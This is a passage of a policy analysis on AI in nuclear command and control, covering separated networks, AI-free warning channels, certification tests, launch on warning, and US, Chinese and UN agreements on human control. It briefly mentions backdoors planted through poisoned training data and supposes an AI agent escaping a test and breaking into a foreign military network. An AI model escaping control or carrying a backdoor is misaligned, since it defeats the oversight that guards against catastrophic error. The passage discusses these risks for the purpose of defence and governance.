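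Separate networks would make it much harder for an intruder, or a misbehaving AI program, to get from a planning office into the launch system. Engineers can enforce the separation with a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A maintenance program could then read the temperature of a missile's batteries and predict a failure, but it could not send anything back. However, somebody has to carry software updates in by hand, which is slow and gives an attacker another way in. Separation also can't stop a fault that the owners install themselves. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, warns that poisoned training data and tampered code can embed backdoors in AI systems.

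Keeping one warning channel free of AI would protect against a single program misreading satellite and radar data at the same time. That channel would send some of the data to officers through fixed-rule software, over its own lines and to its own screen. Officers should probably write down their reading of that screen before they see the AI's assessment, so that it doesn't influence them. The channel would also need its own computers and data, because a training tape like the one in 1979 could produce a false warning in any program that read it.

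The main objection to requiring confirmation from a second channel is that this channel can miss a real attack. Suppose the AI channel detects 99% of real attacks and the older channel 90%, and the president treats an attack as confirmed only if both detect it. If the channels miss attacks independently, both will detect about 89% of real attacks, so about one in nine would go unconfirmed until the warheads landed. A country without a secure second-strike capability might decide that one channel is enough, and would lose the protection against false alarms.

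### Testing before use

Certification would keep untested software away from nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes three kinds of test. In the first, testers would measure how often a model makes things up, using realistic and possibly classified data. In the second, they would watch operators use it in conditions close to real ones, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. In the third, they would attack the system with known methods and see how the software and its operators respond. The second test matters most for human control, because a program that does well when tested alone may still lead a tired officer to stop checking it.

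Under the memo's plan, several defence and energy agencies would write the framework, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. The AI office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that approves requirements for nuclear weapons. One weakness is that Strategic Command would help write the tests, help run them and then use the software. Another is that the memo proposes guidance, which gives nobody the power to reject a program that fails. An independent tester with a veto would be a stronger check, but would need access to some of the most secret systems in the government.

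Tests also cannot fully reproduce a nuclear attack. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that a program that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. Testing delays updates too. If each retrained model needed six months of tests, a network's defenders would always be using a model at least six months old, while attackers could use the newest one. A faster procedure for security fixes that leave the model unchanged would reduce the problem.

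A failure-rate threshold would give testers a standard to apply. Saltini and Pan's example was a limit of 1 in 10 million a year on the chance of an accidental launch. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without an accident to show that a system met this limit, so engineers would have to calculate the risk from its parts. Suppose software raises a false alarm once every ten years, and three safeguards stand between the alarm and a launch, each of which fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the risk is 1 in 10 million a year. But if the first two rely on the same display, so that the second fails 10% of the time when the first has failed, the risk is ten times higher. The result depends on how independent the safeguards are assumed to be, and a ministry that wanted to approve a program could choose an assumption that put the risk under the limit.

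A comparison with the existing system would be harder to manipulate. The ministry would run the old and new programs on the same recorded launches and simulated attacks, and adopt the new one only if it raised fewer false alarms and missed no more launches than the old one. It could also require officers to switch the program off if its error rate in exercises exceeded a set limit. These rules would stop a government from unknowingly making the system worse, but they would not show that the whole system was safe.

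### Giving up launch on warning

Each of the measures above deals with one source of error. Giving up launch on warning would prevent a launch based on any false alarm, whether caused by AI, a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds, because the president would wait until sensors confirmed an explosion. It would also remove much of the reason for adding AI to speed up warning and planning.

Planning to wait weakens deterrence somewhat, because an enemy would know that it could destroy missiles in their silos and might also hope to kill the president before he gave an order. The threat to the silos is the less serious problem for the United States, since an attacker would need about 800 warheads to aim two at each silo and would still face the submarines. The threat to the president is more serious, because a country that plans to wait must make sure that somebody with authority survives. Giving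 more officers that authority in advance strengthens positive control but weakens negative control.

Russia, with fewer missiles safely at sea, and China, which is moving toward launch on warning, would find the change harder. A president could also break a promise in a crisis, so some analysts want a physical delay before missiles can be launched. President George H. W. Bush set a precedent in 1991 when he took 450 older silo missiles off alert. Critics of such delays usually object that both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and each might think the other was preparing to attack. This is a good reason to protect the missiles that remain on alert, for example by keeping enough submarines at sea, so that neither side gains much by restoring the others first.

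### What Congress has tried

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for one. Congress did not pass the bill, and the following year it wrote the weaker policy statement in section 1638.

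The bill was stronger because officials can't lawfully spend money in defiance of a congressional ban, whereas section 1638 only describes what U.S. policy should be. Both omit most of the uses that are likely soon. The bill's clause on targets might cover software that drafts strike options if that software counts as a weapon system. Early-warning software almost certainly doesn't count as one. The fiscal 2026 defence act's provision on autonomous-weapon waivers has the same gap, because the directive behind those waivers regulates weapons.

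Congress could instead require the Pentagon to list every machine-learning program that contributes to nuclear warning, planning or communications, and to report each one's test results in secret. GAO auditors did similar work when they investigated NORAD's computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. This would be real verification, though only of American forces. The secrecy that rules out foreign inspectors is a much smaller obstacle for auditors who already have security clearances.

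### Biden, Xi and the summits on military AI

In September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI. The summit's non-binding declaration called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons use. China did not sign it, according to *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report in Fortune.

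Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before. China had accepted a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons after declining to sign one that covered all the actions around that decision. It may have objected to the broader wording or simply preferred to deal with Washington directly.

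Sullivan also said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, and called the principle "a good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement therefore did not require either government to change its plans.

The United States and China agreed on even less at the next summit on military AI. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries that met in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration, but neither power did. The NPT conference in May ended without an agreed text, and the reference to human control had already been removed from its draft.

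### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution is not legally binding, but it "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that affirm and implement this, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States would also report to relevant forums on how they were carrying out these policies, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

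The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The nuclear states mostly objected to the text or the forum and did not argue for letting AI launch weapons. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly acted. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. The resolution welcomes AI that could help to verify disarmament, but it lists only dangers from using AI in command systems. Pakistan thought the resolution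 neglected risks beyond command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and how much they disclose about them.

The three Western states' votes seem inconsistent with their 2022 promise of human control. They may have worried about the resolution's scope. The word "critical" limited their promise, but the resolution's demand covers whole command systems, so a strict reader could apply it to every automated relay. The resolution also asks governments to explain how they put their promises into practice, which their own statements had not required.

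The United States and Russia also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5 and set up informal talks in Geneva. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* considers the nuclear resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But the Assembly did put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

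### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its account that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026) compares the two accounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and finds that the arrangement includes no enforcement or verification.

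They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worded it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in any military decisions that "SI makes" (SI is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI)
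- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so all three would apply to it, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weak enough that a human on the loop might satisfy it. None of the three versions clearly covers software that filters warning data, since filtering data isn't a military action.

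China's written account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article does not report that Trump agreed, and it mentions neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that Bessent's agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so he seems unlikely to turn the understanding into a treaty.

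Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things they don't write down. But a Chinese or American officer can't follow a rule that exists only in a finance minister's television interview. The 2024 statement is narrower, but both governments can cite the same sentence.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Traditional arms control worked partly because missiles are large and slow to build. Satellites could photograph silos, and under New START inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. Limits on AI would be harder to check because a program that recommends a nuclear strike can fit on a memory card, and its owner can copy or delete it in minutes.

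Inspectors who could read a program's code might still be unable to tell whether it is used to advise officers or to make the decision itself. Suppose a program ranks three strike options and displays them to an officer, who sends one to the missile crews. The same program could send the first option automatically if somebody changed one setting or connected one cable. Its code and test results would be the same in both cases, because the difference lies in what happens to its output. The owner could make the change as soon as the inspectors left.

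Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code, and check on a later visit that it still matched. But this would only cover the computer they were shown, and a government could run a different program in another bunker. To look for such a program, inspectors would have to search the whole command system.

No nuclear state is likely to allow complete inspection of its command systems. An inspector who learned how a rival receives warnings and sends orders would also learn how to disrupt them, which could weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. Complete inspection could therefore make war more likely, even if it proved that every state was following the limits on AI.

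Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb new technology, and they do so slowly. It also points out that companies developed much of this technology commercially, so some standards and testing methods are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. These are good reasons to think an agreement would not be out of date within months, but they don't solve the inspection problem. A military can still change a program's settings in an afternoon, even if it took ten years to install.

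Some limits would be much easier to check than others. The table gives rough judgements.

| Limit | What a rival could observe | How fast the owner could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the path that sends orders | Almost nothing | Minutes, if the software is ready |
| A warning channel free of AI | A demonstration, at most | Minutes to days |
| A promise not to launch on warning | Almost nothing | Immediately |
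| Warheads stored away from missiles | Storage sites and transport, by satellite and inspection | Hours to days |
| No short-range missiles near a rival's launchers | Bases and vehicles, by satellite | Days to weeks |
| Advance notice of missile tests | The launch itself | At the next test |

The last three limits apply to missiles and warheads rather than to AI, but they would still reduce the harm AI could do. For example, if a state stored its warheads in separate buildings from its missiles, a false alarm could not lead to an immediate launch of those weapons, however much its officers trusted the software. A government that wants protection from a rival's AI may do better to negotiate limits on the rival's missiles than on the AI itself.

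### Confidence without inspection

Lonergan suggests judging the American–Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The arrangements could make either side less likely to misread an accident as an attack, but they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two.

The simplest such step is to agree on what words mean. The White House announced in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the English versions of China's statements after both meetings call it AI. More importantly, Chinese officials may understand "human control" to include a human on the loop. The five nuclear states recognised by the NPT published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, with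 China leading the work, and they could write another for AI. A useful glossary would have to settle hard cases, such as whether an officer who can only veto a program's actions is in control of it.

States could also exchange their doctrines, much as resolution 80/23 urges. Researchers at SIPRI proposed in 2020 that nuclear-armed states become more open about their use of AI and discuss concrete limits on it. A government could list the tasks from which it excludes AI without revealing how it carries them out. Rivals could not confirm the list, but they could compare it with later leaks, budgets and military exercises. A detailed statement is easier to prove false than a vague one, which is probably one reason governments prefer vague statements.

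An incident channel would let one side explain an accident before the other reacted to it. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could report this and help to stop it. Lonergan reports that before the September meeting, Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". But governments don't like to admit such accidents, and the other side may not believe the explanation, because a real attacker would also call the intrusion an accident.

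The message must also reach the people who monitor the warning systems. In January 1995, Russian radar crews at first mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews. An AI incident channel between two finance ministries would have the same weakness unless both sides practised passing messages to their warning centres at night.

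Countries could also hold demonstrations, in which officers from one country watch the other respond to a simulated false alarm, in a mock-up without secret equipment, and see whether the process stops when nobody approves the next step. This would show that the other side had a procedure for false alarms, though it would not prove that the real command centre worked the same way. Both sides might also copy good ideas from each other.

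At the end of 1999, people worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and raise false missile warnings, so the United States and Russia set up a joint centre in Colorado. For several weeks, Russian and American officers sat together and watched shared data on missile launches. As with AI, neither government could inspect the software in the other's command system. The centre allowed a Russian officer who saw something alarming to ask an American in the same room, and neither country had to reveal any code. However, relations were much better then, and a planned permanent centre in Moscow never opened.

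American and Chinese experts are already discussing possible steps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington could both accept. Such work can produce a text for officials to use, though Lonergan's account suggests that both governments still see military AI as an important advantage.

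### Whether a promise is worth having if nobody can check it

The most discouraging precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned a class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had evidence of violations but could not prove how large the programme was. A ban on AI in nuclear command could fail the same way.

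The comparison is less discouraging for AI that could launch weapons by itself. Leaders have their own reasons not to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, whatever their rivals do, so they have little reason to cheat on a promise not to do so. For the same reason, the promise changes little. Governments are more tempted by software that improves warning or speeds up planning, because they may think they need it to keep up with a rival. A promise to limit those uses would therefore be more valuable but harder to trust.

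But the lack of verification matters less here than it does for missiles. A country that destroys half its missiles may become easier to attack if its rival cheats, but keeping an AI-free warning channel reduces a country's own false alarms even if its rival cheats. It is exposed to the rival's mistakes either way. Most of the design limits are therefore worth adopting without any agreement. The main exceptions are limits that could weaken a country's ability to retaliate, such as giving up launch on warning when it has few missiles at sea.

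A written promise can also help people inside a government. An engineer who objects to connecting a new program to the systems that carry launch orders can cite national policy, and a later government would have to cancel that policy openly or ignore it. Other governments can complain if evidence of a violation appears. These benefits depend on a promise specific enough for someone to notice a violation.

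A vague promise can do some harm if it persuades the public or Congress that the problem is solved. The agreement between Biden and Xi is still worth keeping, because neither government had to give anything up and it gave them a shared starting point. As an equally modest next step, the United States and China could use their dialogue to put Bessent's version in writing, state that it covers nuclear weapons, and explain what a person must do to count as "involved".
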